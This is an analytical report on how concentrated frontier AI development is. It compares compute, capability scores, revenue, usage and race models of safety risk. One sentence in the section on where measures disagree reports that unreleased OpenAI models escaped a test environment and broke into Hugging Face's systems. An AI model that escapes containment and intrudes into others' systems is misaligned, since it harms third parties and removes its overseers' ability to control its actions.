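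Grok 4 used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, yet GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher. Both compute figures are speculative, but the errors are probably too small to reverse their order. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than twice GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models.

### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Each year, developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. Estimates of the compute needed range from about a third to a sixtieth of the previous year's requirement, mainly because they measure different things. The last three rates below are calculated from Mertens and colleagues' results, spread over the time between the models they compare.

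| What stays fixed | Whose models count | Compute needed falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a text | Language models in general | 2.8 a year |
| MMLU-Pro score | The average model | about 3.4 a year |
| MMLU-Pro score of 15 percent | The most efficient model from a major developer | about 6 a year |
| MMLU-Pro score of 15 percent | The most efficient model from any developer | about 60 a year |

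Gundlach and colleagues use the first estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, in their model. It measures improvement in text prediction, so it excludes post-training improvements that make a model more useful without lowering its loss. The highest estimate comes from comparing the most efficient small models with a very inefficient early one, at a score that any leading model passed long ago. A developer trying to set a new record should expect a figure much closer to 3 than to 60.

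One way to get these savings is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, such as worked solutions and explanations. The new model's compute figure normally leaves out the compute that went into the stronger one. Epoch AI asks whether it should be included, since a developer can also use one of its own large models to produce training data for a smaller one. We can't correct the figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot or any other developer, because how much they relied on distillation is not public. But a low figure shows only how much compute it took to reach a level of capability once stronger models existed, so it isn't evidence that the developer could have got there first.

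### Do the leaders keep their advantage?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that every developer, including the one with the largest budget, can achieve more with the same spending.

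If training becomes ten times as efficient, a developer with 10^24 FLOP can match an old model that needed 10^25, and a developer with 10^26 FLOP can build a model that would have needed 10^27. The smaller developer gains an existing capability, but the larger one still has a hundred times as much compute and is likely to discover the next capability first. Pilz and colleagues note that a performance ceiling can reduce this advantage. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and additional compute has barely improved it since.

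Gundlach and colleagues argue that diminishing returns will eventually erase most of the advantage even without such a ceiling. They imagine a developer that always spends $1,000 on training and a leader that starts with the same budget but multiplies it by 3.6 every year. Both benefit equally as hardware performance per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. Under the scaling law above, the gap in loss between them grows for a little over three years, peaks at 0.20 and then shrinks. By the tenth year the leader is spending about $340 million, but the gap is down to 0.09.

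The evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost users between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best had come much closer to the best model at any price. This shows that models that are cheap to use have improved, but not that they are cheap to train. In a comparison by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

Whether a shrinking gap in loss matters depends on what we want the model to do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with three of the same authors, proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On a measure with no limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap may stay open or keep growing. The paper gives the example of two software engineers. One checks a coding model's work every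 few hours and wants fewer mistakes, so a cheap model will eventually be almost as good as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks and will keep benefiting from the expensive model.

The ECI has no upper limit, and research that Fogelson and colleagues cite found that a capability index of this kind rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. On such an index, the $1,000 developer would improve about half as fast as the leader and fall further behind every year. The best open-weight models, by contrast, have stayed within a few months of the leaders. Their developers must therefore be increasing their own compute, learning from the leaders, or both.

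A second objection is that finding better algorithms takes compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that both developers get the same progress without spending anything on it, but somebody has to run the experiments that produce it. Epoch AI found that such experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to nearly double to $9 billion in 2025, even as its flagship's final training run got smaller. A developer with a tiny budget could not have discovered how to train GPT-5, no matter how little the final run cost.

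A developer may not have to make a discovery itself if the discovery spreads. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that DeepSeek-R1 passed the same benchmark threshold 4.3 months later. Some know-how spreads more slowly. In Mertens and colleagues' analysis of the smallest models that could reach a fixed score, know-how specific to one developer contributed slightly more than progress shared across the field. The objection is therefore strong for a developer that wants to lead, but much weaker for one content to follow.

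### Counting developers by capability

Another way to compare developers is to count them directly by capability, for example by how far each developer's best model is below the highest ECI score. The table shows this gap for late May 2026, using Epoch AI's scores, and converts points into months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. The last two columns show whether each developer has a known training run above 10^25 FLOP, and whether it has one within a factor of ten of Grok 4's.

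| Developer | Best model with a score | ECI | Points behind | Months behind | Above 10^25 | Within ten times of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 7 | No | No |
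| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 9.2 | 8 | Yes | No |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 9.4 | 8 | Yes | No |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 11.9 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 12.9 | 11 | No | No |

Four developers were within 5 points of the top, seven within 10 and nine within 14, or about a year. These counts are minimums because DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April, had no ECI score yet, and Grok 4 was almost a year old, so a newer xAI model could be closer. The order of the leaders is also uncertain. The 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 156 to 167, and the intervals for the next three developers overlap most of it.

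By the same date, five developers had known training runs within a factor of ten of Grok 4's compute, and thirteen had runs above 10^25 FLOP. The thirteenth is Alibaba, which joined the earlier twelve with Qwen3-Max, speculatively estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The five include all four developers within 5 points of the top. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025), a forum post, had named the same five as the only companies that had enough compute to train a frontier model and were also trying to build artificial general intelligence.

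The count of thirteen is much less useful. It includes Inflection AI, which lost most of its staff in 2024, but not Moonshot, which was less than 8 points below the top score. It also leaves out DeepSeek, because Epoch AI puts V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Raising the threshold enough to remove Inflection AI would also remove Alibaba, and no threshold can include Moonshot without including many weaker developers.

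Counting developers by capability also has problems. A developer that releases nothing falls behind by more than a point a month, even if it is about to release a much better model. GPT-6 Astra had raised the top score to 166 by September, so any developer still relying on its May model had fallen almost 7 points further behind. Epoch AI also refits the whole index when new results come in, which can move a model across a cutoff even if no one has retested it.

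Epoch AI measures more carefully how many months open-weight models lag behind the best models. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no available model was significantly better. On average, the lag was four months and the gap in scores was 8 points. If the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the one it was catching up with, the lag was six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and 7 points.

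The true lag is probably longer than four months. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, and leading companies sometimes keep their best models private. In October 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. However, benchmark organisations often test more closed models than open ones. This exaggerates the lag, because closed models get more chances of a lucky result and so appear to reach a level earlier than they did.

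The measured lag between developers also depends on whether the comparison is with an earlier leader or the current one. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another score combined from several benchmarks. Z.ai's new open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, about the same as GPT-5.4, an earlier leader that was 3.4 months older. By then, however, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60, so Z.ai was still well behind the current leader.

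### Reaching the frontier and catching up with it

Developers now lose the lead much faster than before. GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long as four months (Epoch AI). OpenAI took the lead from Google in December 2025. By Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, Google regained it for two weeks in February, until OpenAI passed it again in March. Anthropic took the lead in June, and OpenAI had regained it by September.

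Those three companies also had the most computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates of capacity put OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI in the same order as the ECI table puts their best models. The exact match is partly luck, since some of the differences are tiny compared with the uncertainty. Better models may also partly explain the greater capacity, because a company with a better model can earn or raise more money for chips. Still, capacity matches the ECI order much better than the size of the largest known training run, which would put xAI first. That makes sense if finding better methods takes as much compute as using them. Total capacity is the best compute measure for predicting which company will reach a new level of capability first.

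Compute is a poor guide to who can catch up. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, but Chinese models have followed after seven months on average and 14 at most (Epoch AI). Most of the Chinese models in the comparison above were trained with between 3 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which the leaders had passed by the time of GPT-4. A developer can plausibly reach last year's frontier if it has enough compute for such a run, good researchers, and access to published methods or a stronger model's outputs.

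Developers that follow the leaders still need more compute each year. DeepSeek used almost three times as much for V4-Pro in April 2026 as for V3 in December 2024, an increase of about 2.2-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year over the longer term, so a developer can stay within a year of the leaders while its share of the compute shrinks.

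## How does compute compare with revenue and usage as a measure?

Akimitsu reports that in July 2026, Chinese developers accounted for about 66 percent of usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese companies own a little over 5 percent of the world's AI compute. These shares can differ so widely because usage and revenue reflect who is selling AI now, while compute indicates who could train a leading model in the future. A developer can attract many customers with a low-priced model that took little compute to train, or assemble a huge stock of chips before it has much to sell.

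### How concentrated are usage and sales?

Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 1,149 from OpenRouter's usage shares on 20 July 2026. This is equivalent to about nine equal-sized suppliers. The largest supplier had 19 percent, and no other reached 16 percent. The calculation leaves out the squared shares of the small suppliers that OpenRouter groups together, so 1,149 is a minimum.

The true figure for all AI use is probably considerably higher. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between models, and its data doesn't include people who use the ChatGPT app or companies that buy directly from Anthropic. Akimitsu cautions that the shares are a snapshot of one platform.

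Usage shares also don't account for price, which varies widely between models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) classes models that charge more than $5 per million input tokens as flagships and those under $0.50 as economy models. If the American models on OpenRouter cost ten times as much per unit of usage as the Chinese ones, American developers would receive about 83 percent of the revenue with 33 percent of the usage.

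Du also estimates an HHI for the sale of access to language models. It fell 54 percent, from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent.

These numbers are hard to rely on. Du collected the prices of 318 models from OpenRouter, 62 historical prices, and Epoch AI's records of how developers trained their models, but none of these data show how much any developer sold. Du acknowledges using proxies for market share but does not explain what they were. The trend also depends almost entirely on OpenAI, whose squared share fell from 4,225 to 1,156. That drop is bigger than the whole index's, so an error in either of OpenAI's two shares would change the result considerably.

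Even if the shares are right, Du understates how concentrated the market is. Du calls it moderately concentrated because its index of 2,086 is below 2,500, but that threshold is out of date. The current threshold for a highly concentrated market is 1,800. The direction of the trend is more believable than its size, since OpenAI had few serious competitors in early 2023.

### Who gets credit for a sale?

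Revenue is harder to attribute to a developer when one company sells another's model. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI had 39 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, Microsoft 30 percent and Google DeepMind 7 percent, but Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models.

If OpenAI and Microsoft count as separate sellers, they contribute 39² + 30² = 2,421 to the HHI. If all the spending on OpenAI's models counts toward OpenAI, the contribution is 69² = 4,761. Both calculations are legitimate, since the first reflects how many companies customers can buy from and the second how many developers those companies depend on. Du's index for early 2024, 3,215, falls between the two, and there is no way to tell which calculation it resembles without knowing how Du treated Microsoft's sales.

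In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) count business relationships instead of sales. They searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs about 36 model developers, then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded or worked with whom. Among 1,204 companies with relationships involving AI models, the HHI was 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 360 on the scale used here. That is the same as if about 28 companies had equal shares.

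This index isn't comparable with the others. It counts an investment of several billion dollars and a small software contract as one relationship each. Cen and colleagues say that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration. They also conclude that concentration has risen since 2022, but one of the measures they cite, the effective number of companies, trended upward, which suggests lower concentration.

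The table compares these measures with the ones based on compute.

| Basis | What it counts | Concentration on a given date | Main distortion | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | Use of models through OpenRouter | HHI 1,149, July 2026 | Leaves out direct customers and ignores price | Which models do people choose when switching is easy? |
| Revenue | Customers' spending on generative AI | OpenAI and Microsoft 69%, end of 2023 | Depends on who gets credit for resold models | Who makes money from AI now? |
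| Business relationships | Publicly reported links between companies | HHI 360, November 2022 to October 2026 | Small deals count as much as huge ones | Which companies do many others deal with? |
| Training compute | FLOP used for known models above 10^25 FLOP | HHI about 2,300, mid-2025 | Leaves out models without an estimate | Who has trained very large models? |
| Compute use | Capacity of five American developers | HHI about 2,220, end of 2025 | Leaves out all other developers | Who could train a leading model soon? |
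| Compute ownership | Chips that companies own | Top five 71%, end of 2025 | Ignores who rents the chips | Who could cut off others' access? |

### When Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's

OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much computing capacity as Anthropic at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, but more than twice the revenue. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue (revenue from a recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year) at over $20 billion, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Epoch AI puts Anthropic's at $9 billion.

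Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose to $30 billion by the end of March 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May, according to Epoch AI. Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) put it above $65 billion at the end of July. In the same month, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, in The Business Times, put OpenAI's at just over $40 billion. If both reports are right, Anthropic had moved well ahead of OpenAI.

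The summer figures are much less certain than those for 2025, and the one for Anthropic comes from a single unnamed source. At the end of September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios) reported an increase of up to 75 percent in less than seven weeks, citing unnamed sources. The increase may be real, or the two OpenAI figures may count different things. Anthropic's revenue had presumably grown since July too, so it is unclear which company was ahead by the end of September.

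OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue fell from about 69 percent at the end of 2025 to 38 percent in the summer. The HHI for the pair barely changed, from about 5,700 to 5,300, so the index alone would not have shown that the leader had changed.

### Does compute follow revenue?

If growing revenue pays for more compute, as Epoch AI argues, a change in revenue should show up later as a change in compute.

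The figures so far fit this reasonably well. In 2025 Anthropic spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing and ended the year with at most 45 percent of its revenue. In 2026 Anthropic's reported revenue overtook OpenAI's, but its compute spending was on course to be only about 58 percent of what OpenAI planned. Anthropic's quarterly compute spending roughly tripled, from about $3 billion in the first quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third, while its annualised revenue grew sevenfold between the end of 2025 and the end of July.

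Construction causes part of the delay. In April 2026 Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of new capacity, most of which will take years to come online. Developers can get capacity sooner by renting existing data centres, as Anthropic did when it took over Colossus 1, but few of that size become available. If compute follows revenue and Anthropic keeps its revenue lead, its capacity should approach or pass OpenAI's over the next year or two.

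But compute can also come before revenue if investors pay for it. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) studied Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment in OpenAI, and Amazon's $8 billion and Google's $2.55 billion investments in Anthropic. The agreements required the developers to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services. Google and Meta can pay for AI chips from their advertising income, whether or not their models earn anything. Two companies' results over less than two years are therefore not enough to establish how long the delay is, or even that revenue usually comes first.

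### Why training costs favour large sellers

Korinek and Vipra explain why the number of developers might shrink even while competition is fierce. A developer has to pay for training before it sells anything, and the cost is the same however many customers it finds. Serving each customer costs comparatively little. The average cost is therefore:

Average cost per token = (training cost ÷ tokens sold) + cost of serving one token

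Korinek and Vipra put the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at $130 million. To recover that amount, a developer that sells 10 trillion tokens needs $13 from every million tokens, while one that sells 100 trillion needs only $1.30. If serving a million tokens costs $10, roughly what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o's output in late 2024, the smaller seller's total cost is $23 per million and the larger seller's is $11.30. A developer can also spread the training cost further by using the same model for many purposes, from checking code to planning holidays.

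Compute is a barrier to entry because a newcomer has to buy or rent enough of it to train a competitive model before earning any revenue. Even so, 17 months after Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, its Grok-2 model placed the company among the top three developers on a leaderboard of user preferences. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

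By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4. Competition had pushed prices down, and many observers said they barely covered the cost of serving users. A developer whose sales cover only that cost doesn't recover what it spent on training, so it needs investors or profits from another business to pay for its next model. A market can therefore look competitive by usage just before some of its developers drop out. Compute may show this earlier, because a developer that can't afford its next training run stops adding capacity while customers are still using its current model.

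The formula leaves out the costs of experiments and of serving users. OpenAI spends far more on experiments than on final training runs, so a large seller's advantage is bigger than in the example. But serving users takes up much of OpenAI's compute, so each extra customer costs it far more than one costs most software companies.

### What worries the competition authorities

Competition authorities have treated compute mainly as something developers need and other companies might withhold. In 2023, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published principles for competition in foundation models, which are general-purpose models that companies can adapt to many tasks. One principle was access to computing power and data. Korinek and Vipra report that the CMA named three risks in a 2024 update: companies that control important inputs might restrict access to them, companies already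 powerful in other markets might distort this one, and partnerships might extend that power.

FTC staff noted that the cloud companies that invested in OpenAI and Anthropic also supply the compute that competing developers need, so they might have a reason to limit sales to those competitors. The partnership agreements might also make it costly for OpenAI and Anthropic to use other clouds, which could struggle to expand without large customers. In an internal document, one cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips.

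A developer's share of compute use doesn't show how dependent it is on its cloud supplier. OpenAI would have the same estimated 28 percent of the five developers' capacity whether it could move to another cloud next month or had to stay with one supplier for years. An authority needs to see the contracts to judge the risks of that dependence.

Neither authority's work settles whether the AI market is too concentrated. The FTC staff wrote that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and it did not define an antitrust market. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (August 2025) considered the report's significance uncertain because the Trump administration's emphasis on AI innovation appeared to be changing the FTC's priorities.

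### Does a large share mean market power?

Economists have long warned against treating concentration as proof of market power, the ability to keep prices above a competitive level. Akimitsu cites a 2019 paper by Berry and colleagues, who argue that showing market power requires a detailed study of the particular industry. Measured concentration also depends on how the analyst defines the market. One study Akimitsu reviews found that more than three-quarters of American industries had become more concentrated since the late 1990s. Another used narrower markets, closer to those in antitrust cases, and found that the median concentration index had fallen between 1994 and 2019.

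A large market share can be a poor guide to competition in AI. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69 percent of spending, which would normally suggest substantial market power, but within a year prices were close to the cost of serving users. Korinek and Vipra learned far more about competition from prices and entry than they would have from that share.

The warning applies even more strongly to compute shares if the aim is to measure market power. Sales shares at least measure what customers buy. Inferring market power from compute requires assuming that a developer with chips will have customers and that having customers will let it raise prices, and both assumptions are uncertain. A developer's compute share may also rise because its model is popular and it needs more chips to serve its users, which could be a sign of healthy competition.

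The warning applies much less if the question is how many organisations could build a leading model, because answering that doesn't require inferring anything about prices. In the market for renting AI chips, a cloud company's share of the available chips is also a reasonable starting point for assessing market power, though not proof of it.

### Where the measures disagree

Meta has a great deal of compute but for a long time had no paying customers for its models. Its AI lab had more than half as much computing capacity as OpenAI at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates. Meta gave its Llama models away, partly because it makes its money from advertising, and Korinek and Vipra note that Llama earned no revenue. A revenue measure would therefore have left out one of the few companies able to train a leading model. A usage measure would have counted some of Llama's use, but not its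 use on people's own computers.

Resellers cause the opposite error. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to other companies' models, so it could take a large share of sales without training a model. IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients need a larger one, according to data Cen and colleagues collected. Counting resellers is useful for measuring how many sellers a customer can choose from, but it would exaggerate the number of organisations able to build a leading model. Resellers that depend on the same developer could also all lose access at once if it stopped supplying them.

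A developer's most capable model may have no customers. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to press reports in the Cen and colleagues dataset. These models had no sales or public users, so measures of revenue or usage would not have counted them. OpenAI's total computing capacity includes the chips that trained and ran them, but no one could infer from that total that the models existed.

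## Is AI development safer with fewer frontier developers?

AI development is probably somewhat safer with fewer frontier developers if the main danger is that developers neglect safety to beat each other. In most mathematical models of AI races, adding competitors makes a disaster more likely. But the risk also depends on how far ahead the leader is, how badly each developer wants to win, and what rivals know about each other. In one model, two competitors can be more dangerous than five. The models leave out the risk of a few companies gaining too much power.

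### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Their model has four variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
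- e is enmity, from 0 to 1, or how much a team minds losing to another.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the level of enmity, so when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

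Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating an equally careful rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. Gain and loss are equal when:

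s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. When µ is 2 and enmity is 1, two teams are completely safe, while five choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60 percent risk of disaster. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from its own carelessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. This table applies their formulas with µ = 2.

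| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 67% | 72% | 70% |
| 12 | 1 | 83% | 85% | 85% |

The percentages are useful for how they change, not as forecasts, because nobody knows the right value of µ. Enmity raises the risk wherever the risk is above zero. Extra teams raise it everywhere in this table, but they can lower it when skill matters more and teams know only their own capability. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

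When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second-place team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At this safety level, the runner-up would have to take so much risk to overtake the leader that it prefers to lose. The number of teams matters only because the top two tend to be closer together when there are more teams. When µ is 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. If the top two teams are tied, the danger is the same with two teams as with five.

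### When extra rivals make a race safer

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, comes close to the opposite conclusion. Each player in his model chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone, whether or not that player would have won. The pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to:

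(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N)

N is the number of players and π is the value of winning, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. If π is 0.1, the pressure is 0.024 with two players and 0.016 with five. The pressure is lower with five because a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide the contest, while the player still faces all of the added danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a team that expects to lose can be careless with little risk to itself.

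Polborn concludes that two competitors are the worst case. That follows from the formula only if the value of winning is less than the loss from a catastrophe. With π at 10, for example, the pressure rises from 0.42 for two players to 0.53 for five. He also finds that all players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends on the player that values winning most. A new competitor could therefore make everyone more reckless if it values winning more than the others do.

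Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) later reached a less reassuring result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a different model in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do them more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

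The model also complicates the case for limiting compute. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer because each firm has more to put into precautions. The assumption that total resources are fixed fits AI only roughly, because a new developer can bring its own money but has to compete with the others for a limited supply of chips.

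### How much is a lead worth?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. The leader's chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here e is the constant 2.718, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and 99 percent if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then improves the odds of winning by more.

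Whether a wide lead is safer than a close race depends partly on how hostile and capable the trailing state is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a trailing state will not use a risky technology before it catches up if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or too weak to have much chance of winning. But a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work. A capable and hostile trailing state may gamble because it sees no safe way to win.

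### What compute data can add

Compute data can supply the number of teams for these models, but the number depends on the compute cutoff. Five developers have known training runs within a factor of ten of the largest, while thirteen have passed 10^25 FLOP. Moving from five teams to twelve raises the risk in the table from 67 to 85 percent at full enmity.

Shares of compute give a rough idea of the leader's margin, though the estimates aren't precise enough to determine whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind was ahead at the end of 2025. Even with exact figures, we wouldn't know how much a margin improves the leader's chance of winning. Suppose a developer's chance is proportional to its capacity raised to some power, as in the contest Polborn uses. If the power is 1, OpenAI has a 28 percent chance among the five largest American developers and Anthropic has 19 percent. If the power is 5, OpenAI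 has 55 percent and Anthropic has 8 percent. We can't determine the right power from the capacity data, and Anthropic did take the lead in capability for part of the summer of 2026.

The data are even less informative about enmity, trust or the value of winning. SpaceX's rental of Colossus 1 to Anthropic might suggest that the two competitors don't regard each other's success as a disaster, but the rent of $1.25 billion a month could also explain the deal.

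### Could publishing compute shares sharpen the race?

If knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous, publishing estimates of developers' compute might do harm. In the table, making capabilities public raises the risk for two teams at full enmity from 33 to 42 percent but hardly changes it for five teams. With µ at 6, however, it raises the risk for five teams from 7 to 33 percent. A strong team that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities has little reason to cut corners, but it may start once it learns that one of them is close behind.

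Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this result depends on how decisive a lead is. When teams publish their capabilities, they may also learn that they are far apart and compete less fiercely. In the model, publishing capabilities makes the race safer unless small leads are highly decisive.

The actual data probably has little effect. Epoch AI's estimates were about eight months old when it published them, and capacity is an imperfect guide to capability. Rivals also have their own information. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic, for example, relies on a figure from OpenAI.

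Developers could also find it easier to slow down if they could quickly see when a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that profit from advancing a technology but risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm can stop permanently at any time. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until a disaster happens.

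Fudenberg and Koh also model firms that each suspect their rival will never stop, whatever happens. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes fast enough.

A developer would need to know whether its rivals have slowed down, but it can't tell this from compute shares. A company that quietly stopped training would still have all its chips, so its estimated capacity would stay the same.

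### The leader's share in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario in which companies automate AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the source of its computing power figures, forecasts that the world's stock will grow from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. It also forecasts that the leading company's share will rise from about 5 percent at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20 percent. Together, these changes would increase the leading company's compute about 40-fold in three years.

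In the scenario, a company's share of the world's compute determines the size of each training run. For a model that trains from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean multiplies 18 million H100e worldwide by the company's 9 percent share, then by the 40 percent of its compute that it spends on training. The result is about 650,000 H100e, which would perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in seven months at 10^15 operations per second each and 30 percent utilization.

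By late 2027, the leader in the scenario no longer uses most of its compute for training and serving customers. It uses 35 percent for research experiments and another 6 percent to run about 600,000 copies of its AI as researchers. In Dean's figures, these AIs speed up research fourfold at the start of 2027 and 50-fold by the third quarter. At 50 times the ordinary pace, a one-month head start equals about four years of ordinary research. If research did speed up that much, a modest lead in compute could become a large lead in capability. Dean calls his breakdown of the leader's compute use a best guess, not an informed forecast.

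Dean's projection of who would have the compute is better founded, and it has held up well so far. The table compares it with Epoch AI's estimates, assuming 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Dean chose OpenAI as the leader purely for illustration.

| Developer | Share of world compute, end of 2024 (Dean) | End of 2025 (Epoch AI) | End of 2027, projected (Dean) |
|---|---|---|---|
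| OpenAI | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| Google's AI development | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| Meta's AI development | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| All five | 21% | 38% | 65% |

OpenAI's plans are also consistent with Dean's projection that the leading company would use about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts that year.

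In this projection, the five developers' share of the world's compute grows substantially, but compute remains about as evenly divided among them as it is now. The HHI among the five would be about 2,270 at the end of 2027, compared with 2,220 at the end of 2025. The leader gets far ahead in the scenario because its AI does the research, not because it has taken compute from its closest rivals, so an index of compute shares would give no warning of its lead.

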